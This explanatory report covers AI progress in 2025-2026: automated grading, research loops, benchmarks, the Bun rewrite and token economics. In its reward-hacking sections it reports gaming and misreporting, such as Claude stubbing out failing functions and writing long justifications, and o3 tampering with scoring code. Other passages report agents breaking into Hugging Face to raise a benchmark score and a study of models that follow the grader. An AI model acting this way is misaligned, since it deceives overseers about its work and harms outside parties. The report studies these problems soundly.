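Outside scrutiny works best when the outsider chooses the test, as AISI did, and can publish a failure without the developer's permission. METR's October review met neither condition, but it still produced criticism that Anthropic can't have welcomed. METR had much more access for its November work, but Anthropic redacted a lot of the results. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating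 AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He defended them on the grounds that the details could help competitors speed up. Anthropic has also promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, as part of its proposals for slowing AI development.

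## 2025 and 2026: AI systems take over the optimising

People did most of the optimising in the cases so far. Engineers at Meta chose which version of Llama 4 to enter in the Arena, and researchers at Anthropic chose the training data that lowered the blackmail rate. By 2026 software was doing more of this work. It graded answers, supplied practice tasks, rewrote prompts and scaffolds, and ran research experiments from idea to result. Automating each task saves labour, but it also removes a point at which somebody used to look at the work.

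### Grading without readers

Simple graders, such as programs that run a model's code against tests, have long been used. Newer graders are language models that judge things a simple program can't, such as whether an agent got its score without cheating.

*NatureBench* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used such a judge. It turned 90 papers from journals in the Nature family into tasks in which an agent has four hours to match or beat the published result. The agent gets the data and a description of the problem, but not the paper's method. A scoring service outside the agent's reach grades each attempt. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then checks the run for shortcuts, such as made-up outputs or answers recovered from the data. It threw out 13 of the 89 runs in which GPT-5.5 had earned a score, and none by Claude Opus 4.6 or 4.7. Since the judge is also a Claude model, a second judge from another company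 would make that difference more convincing.

Automatic graders usually miss bad questions that a person grading by hand would notice. Language models did most of the work of building the NatureBench tasks, and about 160 tasks passed a review that included 36 automated checks. Wang and colleagues then let agents attempt these tasks and had people review the problems that came up, which left only 90 tasks.

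### Benchmark tasks as practice

Reinforcement learning needs tasks, a place to attempt them and an automatic score, and a benchmark supplies all three. Wang and colleagues say they eventually want to turn the material behind their benchmark into training data for scientific agents. Developers who do this no longer need people to write example answers for every task. But they can no longer use the benchmark as a held-out test, so they need new tasks to measure what the training achieved.

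A grader rewards a model only for the result, whereas a written answer shows it how to do the work. Suppose a model attempts a programming task honestly 90% of the time, and half of these attempts pass. In the other 10% it writes code that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected outputs, which always passes. If each round of training makes an approach more common in proportion to its average score, the ratio of cheating to honest attempts doubles every round. It starts at 1 to 9 and reaches 16 to 9 after four rounds, so the model then cheats in nearly two thirds of its attempts. Real training is more complicated, but it has the same weakness, because the grader gives full marks to code that a person reading it would reject.

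### Tuning prompts and scaffolds

Other programs leave the model unchanged and adjust the prompts or the order of steps in the system around it. *On the missing benchmarks layer and a potential solution* (Daniel, Ibañez and colleagues, 2026) describes how these optimisers take a benchmark and an AI system as inputs, try changes, and look for versions that score higher. Without a benchmark, the program has no scores to compare. Daniel and colleagues run a site for Latin American benchmarks, so they have a reason to stress this, but it follows from how the programs work.

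Someone who tunes prompts by hand reads answers along the way, and may see that a new instruction has made them worse in a way the score doesn't measure. An optimiser that uses only the score can't detect this.

*BOXBOX* (Tan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of tuning a scaffold automatically. The agents had four hours to make real software run faster without changing what it does. A separate judge timed each submission and checked its outputs against hidden cases. All the agents used GPT-5.6 Luna and started from the same scaffold, and each method had three runs on each of 50 projects.

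| When the scaffold changed | Speed-up after four hours | Model cost per run |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1.44 times | $23.22 |
| Beforehand, using other projects | 1.28 times | $24.56 |
| Between attempts, under a separate controller | 1.54 times | $12.98 |
| During the task, at the agent's request | 1.70 times | $16.43 |

With a speed-up of 1.70, a job that took 17 seconds takes 10. In the last method, which gives the paper its name, the agent can pause its work, review its own record and rewrite any part of its scaffold. If the new version fails, a separate program restores the old one. In a smaller comparison on 14 projects, the speed-up fell from 1.58 to 1.35 when the agent could edit only certain parts of the scaffold.

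Each score is based on the run's best submission so far, so lucky timings inflate the scores a little. But luck is unlikely to explain the whole gap between 1.44 and 1.70 across 50 projects.

Tuning beforehand did worse than no tuning. One reason was a check that the optimiser added during tuning, after agents reported speed-ups that might have been measurement noise. The check blocked any submission without proper timings, but on one of the test projects it looked for the evidence in the wrong folder. A person watching would probably have stepped in after the first few blocked requests, but the check went on to block 473 of them over 3 hours and 46 minutes of a four-hour run.

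Automated tuning can also add checks that work. An agent speeding up a compiler measured a 9.4% gain from one change. When it ran the old and new versions alternately, their times were almost identical, so the gain had been noise. The agent built alternating runs into its scaffold, used them to reject several more changes, and went on to cut the official running time from 6.3 seconds to 5.8.

### An automated research loop

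Other systems improve the recipe for training a model. *Auto-Research Arena* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested seven of them on a small scale. The systems start with a program that trains a language model with 50 million parameters for ten minutes on a single chip.

Quality was measured in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of unseen text using the model's predictions. A byte that the model gave a probability of one half takes 1 bit, and a byte that it gave a quarter takes 2 bits, so a lower score means better predictions.

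Their simplest system, Sequential Search, works like this when the goal is faster training:

1. **Objective.** The program must get below 1.05 bits per byte in as little training time as possible. It may not use more parameters, memory or arithmetic per token than set limits, which roughly match the starting program.
2. **Proposal.** A language model reads the current program and the results of all earlier experiments, and proposes a change, such as a different network design.
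3. **Coding.** Another session of the model makes the change in a separate copy of the program.
4. **Test.** The new program trains for up to ten minutes, and an evaluator checks it against held-out text every 30 seconds.
5. **Selection.** If the new program meets every limit and reaches the required quality sooner, it replaces the current one. If not, the system discards it but keeps the result on record.
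6. **Repetition.** The system goes back to step 2 until it has used up 100 experiments, which is about 17 hours of training.
7. **Final result.** The evaluator reports the best program that met all the limits.

Speech researchers once did this hill climbing by hand, but software now also chooses the next step. The final score comes from the same held-out text that guided the search, and each program trains only once, so part of the winner's lead may be luck.

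The measured gains are much too large for luck to explain. These are the best results from systems that used Claude Opus 5:

| Target | Starting program | Best program found |
|---|---|---|
| Time to reach the required quality | 600 seconds | 210 seconds |
| Training text needed | 399 million tokens | 152 million tokens |
| Parameters | 50.3 million | 13.2 million |
| Peak memory | 44.0 GiB | 0.37 GiB |

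Each row comes from a separate search, so no single program achieved all four results. Sequential Search came second overall with both language models that Chen and colleagues tried, ahead of several far more elaborate systems. A method that tuned only a fixed list of settings came last.

### Using up the slack

The searches for smaller models show what happens to a quality that the objective only limits. Chen and colleagues ran Sequential Search with three different limits on bits per byte, for 30 experiments each:

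| Limit on bits per byte | Smallest model found | Its bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| 1.02 | 26.5 million parameters | 1.0195 |
| 1.05 | 18.9 million parameters | 1.0497 |
| 2.0 | 0.7 million parameters | 1.9963 |

Each time, the system gave up almost all the quality its instructions allowed. An engineer with the same instructions might have done the same, but might also have asked whether anyone wanted a model as poor as the last one. With automated search, somebody has to write down every important limit in advance.

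The ten-minute test was another such limit. Chen and colleagues took six winning programs from the searches for faster or more economical training and trained each again from scratch for an hour. Several did well at first, and one reached in 30 minutes a quality that the starting program took about 48 minutes to reach. But by the end of the hour all six had fallen behind the starting program. It finished at 0.9295 bits per byte, while the six finished between 0.9365 and 0.9765.

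The main reason seems to be the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the model. Programs usually lower it towards the end of training so that the model settles. In two of the winning programs it reached its minimum before the half-hour mark, so the model learned little after that. The search had found good recipes for a short run, but a laboratory that wanted the best model after an hour would have been wrong to choose them.

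The ideas held up better than the programs. Chen and colleagues gave a new search a library of the earlier discoveries and let it train each candidate for up to an hour. Its best program reached 0.9112 bits per byte with the same number of parameters as the starting program. None of the 56 working candidates in the first round beat the starting program, but 203 of the 305 across all rounds did, so the gain does not depend on one lucky run. The experiment used only very small models, so it can't show whether the same ideas would help a commercial one.

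### Against published results

NatureBench asks more of an agent than a faster training run, because the agent has to find its own method for a scientific problem. Its main measure is the relative gap between the agent's score and the published one:

gap = (agent's score − published score) / published score

For measures of error, where lower is better, the sign is reversed. If a paper reports 80% accuracy and the agent reaches 88%, the gap is 0.1. Wang and colleagues counted a clear win only when the gap was above 0.1.

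The best of twelve models, Claude Opus 4.7, won clearly on 17.8% of the tasks and at least matched the paper's result on 47.8%. Stronger models have appeared since the test in June 2026, so these figures are out of date. A clear win is also impossible on some measures. If a paper reports 95% accuracy, even a perfect score beats it by only 0.05.

Other features of the test also make the agents look better than they are. They see their exact test score after each submission and keep the best one. Wang and colleagues reviewed the tasks most at risk and found that frequent submissions were nearly always honest attempts to improve, though these can still overfit to the test.

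The agents succeeded mostly through ordinary engineering. In 45.5% of the successful runs, they turned the scientific question into a standard prediction problem and trained a model on it. Only 8.3% of successes came from a different method chosen by reasoning about the science. Among the failures, 45.1% came mainly from a poor choice of method and 24.4% from too little time or computing power. An automated loop can improve a method quickly, but these agents often started with the wrong one.

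### How Bun changed language in 11 days

Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, is the clearest example of automation shortening the path to a product. Users download it more than 22 million times a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory largely by hand, and this caused a steady stream of crashes and memory leaks. Rust, another programming language, rejects many memory errors before the program can run.

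In May 2026, Sumner supervised many copies of Claude as they rewrote Bun from Zig to Rust in 11 days. The Zig code had 535,496 lines, and Sumner (2026) estimates in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that a small team would have needed a full year to rewrite it, with no time for new features or security fixes.

Sumner first spent about three hours working out with Claude how each pattern in Zig should look in Rust, and tried the process on three files. Claude then translated all 1,448 files. For each file, one copy of Claude wrote the code, two others reviewed it for faults and another made the corrections. The reviewers saw only the changes, not the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. One reviewer found that the program would have freed the same memory twice, in code that looked fine and compiled.

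None of the new code worked at first. The compiler reported about 16,000 errors, and 64 copies of Claude worked through them in parallel. Two days after the first full run of Bun's own tests, the number of failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23. By the end of the 11 days, the tests passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor.

Bun's existing tests made this possible. Programmers usually write a program's tests in the same language as the program, so rewriting it in another language means translating the tests too, and a mistake in the translated tests can hide a mistake in the code. Bun's tests are JavaScript-style programs that Bun runs, and they check its behaviour from the outside. The same tests, with about a million individual checks, therefore worked on both the old and new versions. Claude could check its work against tests that people had spent years building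 and that errors in its translation couldn't affect.

The old code also helped, because it defined almost everything the new code should do. A team building something new has neither the old code nor the tests, so it is unlikely to save as much.

Sumner's account includes a small case of reward hacking. When told to get every part of the program to compile, Claude removed errors by replacing the functions that caused them with empty placeholders. It also wrote long comments to justify its workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within hours.

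Automation replaced both the programmers and most of the human code review. Sumner watched the process and read outputs, but nobody could read a million new lines in 11 days. The tests and the reviewing models had to catch what a human reviewer would have caught, and behaviour that no test covers could still have changed. Sumner also used an early version of Claude Fable 5 and works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so the post is partly advertising. But outsiders can easily check its main claim. In July, Willison searched the installed files of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and found the names of 563 Rust source files from the new Bun, so Anthropic was already shipping it to users about 11 weeks after the rewrite began.

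### From cheating on tests to following the grader

In June 2025, *Recent frontier models are reward hacking*, by METR staff, described cases that were harder to spot than Claude's empty placeholders. Leading models of the time had tampered with the code that scored them, or found the reference answers and submitted them. OpenAI's o3 did this in about 30% of its runs on one set of research tasks, where it could read the scoring code, and in less than 1% of its runs on a larger set of software tasks.

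Newer models still cheat on evaluations. In 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest cheating rate METR had recorded for any public model in its standard scaffold. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to score well on a benchmark.

Counting such incidents doesn't explain why they happen. A model may have learned particular tricks, or it may have learned a broader habit of working out what the grader rewards and producing it. The broader habit is hard to detect, because a model that follows the grader behaves the same as one that follows its developer whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants.

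Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. They made two copies of a model and trained each on roughly 9,000 invented documents, such as memos, articles and training manuals. One copy's documents claimed that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty. The other copy's documents claimed the reverse. Both copies then faced a programming task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The measure is the difference between the two copies:

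gap = rate of broken promises when the grader rewards finishing − rate when the grader rewards honesty

If the model follows its developer, the gap should be negative, because the leaders want honesty in the first case. A positive gap means the model follows the grader instead.

The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, applied this to versions of o3 saved at different stages of one reinforcement-learning run. An early version broke its promise 40% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 24% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For a late version the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

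They saw a similar but less uniform trend on 14 coding tests that used harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. When the grader wasn't involved, the versions' sensitivity to the supposed wishes of users or leaders changed much less. To check the method, they trained three models, one each to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leaders, and on short programming tasks the method identified the right target each time. Another model, which other people had trained to cheat on tests, followed the grader far more than the original did, and its average gap rose from 33 points to 86.

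This is good evidence that the habit grew during that run, but the o3 versions had no safety training, and OpenAI never released them. Both sets of documents also had the side effect of making the early version break fewer promises than before. o3 dates from 2025, so the size of the effect in current models is unknown.

The finding matters for the safety tests in the previous section because a model that follows the grader should do well on them for the same reason it does well in training. Højmark and colleagues add that training against bad behaviour may teach such a model only what graders reward in that setting.

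Højmark and colleagues expect models to follow graders more as developers do more reinforcement learning, because this strategy scores well in many different environments. In a simplified example, a developer has enough computing power for 10,000 practice attempts, divided equally among different kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind gets 1,000 chances to earn a reward if there are ten kinds, but only ten chances if there are a thousand. Working out what the grader checks can help in all 10,000 attempts, however many kinds there are.

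That is a problem for developers, who often add variety to stop models from learning narrow tricks. But the same arithmetic favours every general strategy, including doing the task properly. Which one a model learns also depends on how often the grader rewards something other than good work.

### Checking becomes the slow step

Better graders take time to build, and software has sped up almost all the work around them, so making sound tests takes up a growing share of the total effort. An automated researcher can try a hundred changes to a training recipe in about a day, but how well it picks the best one depends on the test it uses.

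This should slow developers less where a cheap, trustworthy test already exists, as it did for Bun, than where someone still has to make one.

Tan and colleagues recorded the work needed to make a benchmark task. They began with 103,475 software projects, which automated filters cut to 239. For each task in the final set, an agent proposed ways to measure speed and correctness and tried to cheat its own tests, while a person reviewed the results and asked for repairs. A finished task took an average of 9.1 hours and 12 exchanges between the agent and the reviewer, and the agent's work cost $11.35.

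## 2025 and 2026: from scores and prices to deployment

Developers cut prices and raise benchmark scores partly because they expect customers to respond. By late 2026, there was enough sales data to start checking whether customers do.

### Coal and tokens

In *The Coal Question* (1865), the English economist William Stanley Jevons argued that Britain would burn more coal as its steam engines became more efficient, because steam power would become cheaper and people would find many more uses for it. This idea, now called the Jevons paradox, is popular with AI investors. In January 2025 a cheap model from the Chinese company DeepSeek caused the chipmaker Nvidia's shares to fall 17% in a single day. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, responded "Jevons paradox strikes again!", as Freedom Bunker's *It's Very Clear In The Data* (2026) recalls. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the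 price of a token had fallen more than 90% since 2023, while spending on language models had doubled since late 2025.

Jevons's claim was about the coal that engines burned, not the work they did. In AI, computing power corresponds to the coal and tokens to the work. People usually buy more of something when it gets cheaper, so a rise in token use alone is not a paradox. The paradox occurs only if people buy so many more tokens that the total computing power used to produce them also rises. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* that in a competitive market, where prices match costs, this happens when total spending rises.

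Whether spending rises depends on the price elasticity, roughly the percentage rise in use that goes with a 1% fall in price. For large changes, economists compare logarithms:

elasticity = ln(new use / old use) / −ln(new price / old price)

If the price halves and use doubles, the elasticity is 1 and spending stays the same. If use triples instead, the elasticity is about 1.6 and spending rises by half. If use rises by only half, the elasticity is about 0.6 and spending falls by a quarter.

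### OpenRouter's 44-fold year

OpenRouter is a marketplace where developers can use hundreds of models through one account. Its 2026 figures appear in UDN's *難怪Anthropic本周跌破發行價 支持AI成長展望的經濟理論已失靈* (2026), a Taiwanese news report based on a MarketWatch article. By late November, token use had risen 44-fold since the start of the year and spending 7.6-fold. Dividing 7.6 by 44 gives 0.17, so the average price had fallen 83%. The elasticity for the year is:

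ln 44 / −ln 0.17 = 3.78 / 1.77 = 2.1

The quarterly elasticity fell from 5.5 to 1.6 in the third quarter, and to 1.2 in the fourth quarter so far. The 5.5 is probably a poor measure of customers' sensitivity to price, because prices had barely moved. YipitData, a company that sells market data, found that token prices had fallen only 6% by the end of May across OpenRouter and the large cloud services. If use rises 40% while the price falls 6%, the formula gives 5.4, even if every new customer came for reasons other than price.

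The figure for the whole year has the same weakness. Developers released new models in 2026 and customers found new uses for them, so usage would have grown even at the old prices. If it would have grown 7.6-fold anyway, lower prices explain only the remaining 5.8-fold rise, and the true elasticity is 1. If it would have grown tenfold, the elasticity is about 0.8.

Growth of that kind is plausible. *The Current State of AI Tokenomics* (Walker, 2026) reports that OpenRouter processed about half a trillion tokens a week in January 2025. Demirer and colleagues report that it processed more than 100 trillion over the year, an average of about 2 trillion a week, while the average price per token stayed fairly constant. Use therefore grew severalfold at about the same average price, although customers got better models for their money.

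OpenRouter is also a small and unusual part of the market. *AI Premium*, by Borri, Tsyvinski and Liu, reports that it carries about 2% of the world's AI tokens. Some of its growth must come from developers who previously bought the same tokens elsewhere.

### Same model, different price

Demirer and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of price by comparing companies that host the same open-weight model, so that differences in model quality can't distort the result. They used 32,539 observations, each covering one model at one provider on one day.

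The simplest estimate of the elasticity, which ignored differences between models, was 0.55. That is too low, because better models cost more and attract more use. Comparing providers of the same model raised the estimate to 1.08. Allowing for lasting differences between providers and daily changes in each model's popularity gave 1.11, with a standard error of 0.22, so the true value could easily be below 1.

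Even 1.11 is probably too high for the market as a whole. When a customer switches to a cheaper provider, the switch counts as a large response to price, but the customer may not use any more AI. OpenRouter's software also sends many requests to cheaper providers automatically. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the Jevons paradox is unlikely to hold in the short run, but say it might hold over several years, since companies take time to decide how to use a cheaper technology. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion OpenRouter tokens, also found that overall demand responded weakly to price, but some very cheap models attracted so many new uses that total token use rose.

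OpenAI's price cuts in the summer of 2026 were closer to an experiment. From July 27 to August 14, OpenAI halved the OpenRouter prices of two new models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, while a third model, Sol, stayed at full price. It also cut the list prices of Terra and Luna on July 30. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports the changes in use, and the spending column multiplies them by the price for most of the period.

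| Model | Total price cut from July 30 | Daily tokens | Approximate spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terra | 60% | 5.6 times as many | 2.2 times as much |
| Luna | 90% | 13.8 times as many | 1.4 times as much |
| Sol | None | 1.1 times as many | 1.1 times as much |

The implied elasticities are about 1.9 for Terra and 1.1 for Luna. But about three quarters of the market share the two models gained came from other developers' models, so much of the increase in use came from people switching models. In the first six days after the discounts ended, use of Terra and Luna was 38% higher than during the discounts. The models had launched only on July 9 and were evidently still gaining users for reasons other than price.

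### Spending stalls at American businesses

Ramp, which issues corporate cards and tracks expenses, can see what tens of thousands of American businesses pay for AI. Its records show that spending on tokens grew rapidly until the summer of 2026, then suddenly slowed.

| Period | Change in spending |
|---|---|
| January 2025 to January 2026 | 13-fold rise |
| July 2026 | 42% rise |
| August and September 2026 together | 1.5% rise |
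| October 2026 | 1.65% rise |

The first figure is from Ramp's *The tokenmaxxing comedown* (2026) and the next two are from UA.News' *Spending on AI tokens rose only 1.5% in August–September*, which relays a TechCrunch article. Ramp's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026) gives the October figure and reports that the average price per token had fallen 21% in a month. If the spending and price changes cover the same weeks, businesses used about 29% more tokens, which implies an elasticity of about 1.1, close to OpenRouter's 1.2 for the same season.

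The size of the slowdown depends on the dates compared. UA.News also reports that spending rose 8.9% between September 23 and October 23. Ramp's co-chief executive, Eric Glyman, said in November that "Jevons paradox broke", but added that this might not be permanent.

In *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?*, the venture capitalist Tunguz (2026) looks at a longer period and is more optimistic. Tunguz reports that token use among Ramp's customers rose 11.1-fold while spending rose 4.7-fold, and calculates a price elasticity of 4.3 by assuming that prices fell 43%. But the figures for use and spending imply that prices fell 58%, which lowers the elasticity to 2.8. Like OpenRouter's yearly figure, this estimate treats all growth in use as a response to price. Tunguz also reports that Anthropic's sales grew 13.6-fold to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, which is strong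 evidence of demand but predates the slowdown.

Lower prices have done less to bring in new customers. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) reports that the price per token fell 41% between March and the end of the summer. The share of businesses paying for AI rose by only 0.4 percentage points in August, 0.6 or 0.7 in September and 1 in October, when it reached 56.8%. Just 1% of firms account for 80% of what businesses spend on OpenAI and Anthropic. The top 1% spend a median of $10,200 per employee per month, compared with $16.32 at the median firm. Halving the price would save the median firm about $8 per employee per month, so the price of tokens is probably not what keeps it from using more AI.

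Customer support may be an exception. Its share of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October. A cheap, fast model may be good enough for this kind of work, so growth there would support the view that lower prices open up new uses over time.

### Why did spending slow?

Ramp first suggested that summer holidays might explain the flat spending, since many engineers take time off in August. It ruled this out a month later in *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3*, because token use had kept rising while spending stayed flat.

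Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, mainly blames competition between the leading developers. In September OpenAI halved the prices of GPT-6 Sol and Luna, and Anthropic also made large price cuts. Kharazian disagrees with commentators who think customers have realised that they don't need the best models. "People are still buying the Ferrari", Kharazian said in IT Brew's *A survival guide for your AI bills*, and the best models are getting much cheaper. Ramp's October data support Kharazian's view, since the leading models' share of spending rose from 67.7% to 69.5%.

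Others, such as Steve Hou of the research company Silicon Data, put more weight on customers moving to cheaper models (Phillips, 2026, *The AI boom has a new complication*). Ramp had also heard from businesses that made a standard model the default for all their staff. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* found that many customers did not consider Claude Fable 5 worth its price, although it was the most capable model available. Hou's explanation fits OpenRouter's data better than Ramp's. Open-weight models, which are usually cheaper, account for about 60% of OpenRouter's tokens, according to Walker, but only 6.4% of Ramp's AI customers use services that offer them.

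Fixed budgets could produce an elasticity of almost exactly 1. In *Jevons Paradox in AI*, Dubach (2026) imagines a bank that has budgeted $2 million for AI contract review. If the price falls tenfold, the bank can review ten times as many contracts with the same budget. A manager would struggle to justify a bigger budget for a cheaper product, so spending would stay flat until the next budget round.

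The change may also come partly from counting the same text many times. Chris Clark, a co-founder of OpenRouter, told Phillips that agents lower the average price because they send the same text repeatedly. Providers store, or cache, this text and charge much less to reuse it. Suppose an agent takes 20 steps, each adding 1,000 tokens to the record, and sends the whole record so far at every step. It sends 210,000 tokens in all, of which only 20,000 are new. If cached tokens cost a tenth as much as new ones, then compared with sending the 20,000 tokens once, the bill is about twice as high, the token count is 10.5 times as high, and the average price per token is 81% lower. The formula gives an elasticity of 1.4, although no provider has changed its prices.

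Some of the earlier growth had little value. In the first half of 2026, companies began to rank employees by how many tokens they used. SemiAnalysis reports that Meta's staff used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, and that some ran agents for hours to win titles such as "Token Legend". The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* describes developers elsewhere who did the same so that colleagues wouldn't think they were avoiding AI. Token use stopped being a sign of useful work once managers rewarded it, an example of Goodhart's law. Uber spent its annual budget for coding tools in four months and then limited each employee to $1,500 a month. Limits like these would slow spending even if people valued AI as much as before.

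Ramp's records also miss many direct contracts and purchases through cloud companies. Tunguz notes that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through such channels. If large customers moved to these channels in the autumn, Ramp would record a slowdown that Anthropic did not experience.

Price cuts and fixed budgets together explain why use rose while spending stayed flat, but the data aren't enough to determine how much each contributed. Lower prices probably increase use. The evidence that they increase it enough to raise total spending is much weaker, and the best estimates of price elasticity are too close to 1 to establish whether they do.

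### Exam questions and paid projects

A low price matters less if a model can't do the job, so developers also hope that higher scores will lead to more useful work. Two benchmarks allow a rough comparison.

Humanity's Last Exam consists of about 2,500 questions written by specialists on more than a hundred subjects, with short answers that a program or a model can check. In *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), Phan and colleagues reported a best score of 8%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2, with the help of tools, scored 74.2% in November 2026. The 2025 score was low partly because the makers rejected questions that leading models of the time could already answer.

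The Remote Labor Index tests whether an AI agent can complete freelance projects that clients have paid people to do. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), with 240 projects such as animations, architectural plans and small games. The agent gets the client's brief and files, and human judges decide whether its work is at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of the projects. Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in its launch results.

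| Benchmark | First result | November 2026 | Average rise per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 8% (January 2025) | 74.2% | 3.0 points |
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% (October 2025) | 41.3% | 3.0 points |

Performance on paid projects has therefore risen about as fast as performance on the exam, which is evidence against the idea that developers have only made models better at passing tests. But a high exam score doesn't guarantee a high score on projects. Claude Opus 5.5 got 68% on a refined version of the exam in October, and only about 21% on the Remote Labor Index.

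Somebody has to check which of an AI's results are acceptable, so a score of 41.3% doesn't mean that companies can simply hand over 41.3% of their freelance work. Suppose a project costs $200 when a person does it, and an AI attempt costs $10 plus $40 for a person to check the result. If the AI succeeds on 41 of 100 projects, the client pays $5,000 for the attempts and checks and $11,800 for people to do the other 59. The total is $16,800, compared with $20,000 without AI. At a success rate of 21%, the total would be $20,800, so the client would save money by not using AI.

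In this example, AI becomes worthwhile once it succeeds on 25% of projects. A modest rise in a score therefore affects deployment only if it crosses that threshold, but the effect can then be large. Cutting the AI's price from $10 to $1 per project would save the client $900 on the 100 projects, while halving the cost of checking would save $2,000.

### The work around the task

A freelance project is also simpler than most office work in one respect, because the client has already collected the files and decided what to ask for. Employees often have to do both themselves.

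*Harder than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes technical difficulty from organisational difficulty. Technical difficulty is how hard a job is for someone who already has a clear goal, the necessary information and the authority to act. Organisational difficulty comes from having to get those things from other people.

Their example is a human resources employee who must work out, after a merger, how long certain staff have officially worked for the company. The calculation is trivial, but the answer may depend on a handbook, the merger agreement, an outside consultant, a benefits administrator and former employees. Some sources may contradict each other, some information may be confidential, and a deadline may determine whom to ask first. By contrast, a hard engineering problem with a complete specification is organisationally simple.

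To see how often benchmarks include such conditions, they examined 522 prominent ones for six features:

- tasks that depend on one another
- information spread among several people or documents
- limits on who may make a decision
- steps whose order or timing matters
- people with conflicting interests
- circumstances that change during the work

Only 118 of the benchmarks, or 23%, were described as covering any of the six. These mostly covered the easier forms, such as following a written policy or reconciling documents, and hardly any involved working with colleagues.

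This shows a gap in what benchmarks measure, but not how badly models perform on what is left out. Barres and colleagues offer organisational difficulty as one of several possible reasons why AI's economic effects have been modest compared with its progress on tests. Two of the four researchers work for Mercor, a company that helps to create benchmarks and training data, so they have an interest in the demand for new kinds of test. Such tests would also be hard to build, because the usual shortcut is to have language models play the co-workers, and nobody has established that they behave enough like real people.

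Business data fit the idea that people still have to manage much of the work. Ramp's economists reasoned that agents working by themselves would be almost as busy at weekends as on weekdays. An even spread would put 14% of token use on Sundays. Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026) reports that Sunday's share fell from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as for ordinary card purchases. Agents generate more of OpenRouter's tokens than people do, so the likely explanation is that employees start most agents during working hours. Weekend use might also stay low because many jobs only arise when customers and colleagues are at work.

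Supervision can also be expensive. Eric Syphard of the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton told IT Brew about customers who spent more on agents that monitor other agents than on the original application. Uber's chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, said it was hard to link higher spending on Claude to more value for customers. These anecdotes can't establish how common the problem is, but they show why token use is a poor measure of useful work.

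### More releases, less testing?

Developers are releasing models more frequently, and people often claim that competition makes them rush models from training to release. OpenRouter added 362 models in the first nine months of 2026, more than in all of 2025, according to Walker. OpenAI released at least four numbered versions of its main model between April and November 2026, from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6.2, whereas nearly three years passed between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

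Releasing a model late also costs its developer money. Demirer and colleagues found that the leading model on OpenRouter usually kept first place for only a few months. The ten most popular models of December 2025 accounted for about 60% of the site's use, and none of them had existed in February. If a developer expects its model to lead for 20 weeks, four extra weeks of testing could take away a fifth of that time. Kharazian says that a new release can move billions of dollars of business spending from one provider to another within a month.

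Frequent releases don't prove that each model gets less testing. A developer can test several models at once, and a small update may need fewer checks than a new generation. The relevant figure is the time between the end of training and release, but companies rarely publish it.

GPT-4 is one of the few models for which the time between the end of training and release is known. It finished training in August 2022 and went on sale about seven months later, in March 2023. The Financial Times reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025) that some testers of o3 had less than a week for safety checks, while testers of GPT-4 had six months. Sources familiar with the testing blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. The report is good evidence that some testers had less time, but its explanation for the change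 comes from unnamed sources.

By contrast, Anthropic's documented four-month delay of its Mythos models shows that competition doesn't always prevent delays. These cases from two companies can't show whether testing time has fallen across the industry or how much competition contributed to any fall.

### Amodei's waiting period

Some AI developers now want laws that would slow them down. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed his call.

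In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei, who opposes a general pause, outlined a law for the leading developers. The law would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

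The waiting period applies to a company's own use of the model. A company that delayed only the public release could still let the new model write code and run experiments for its successor, so the automated work described in the previous section would not slow down. Sixty to 90 days is about the usual gap between versions in 2026.

The case for a law depends on the assumption that companies would like to slow down but would lose too much by doing it alone. Suppose two companies are competing for a market worth $2 billion. If both rush or both wait, they split it equally, but if both wait, each also avoids an expected $0.5 billion in accident damage. If only one waits, the other takes the whole market.

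| | Rival waits | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Company waits | $1.5 billion | $0 |
| Company rushes | $2 billion | $1 billion |

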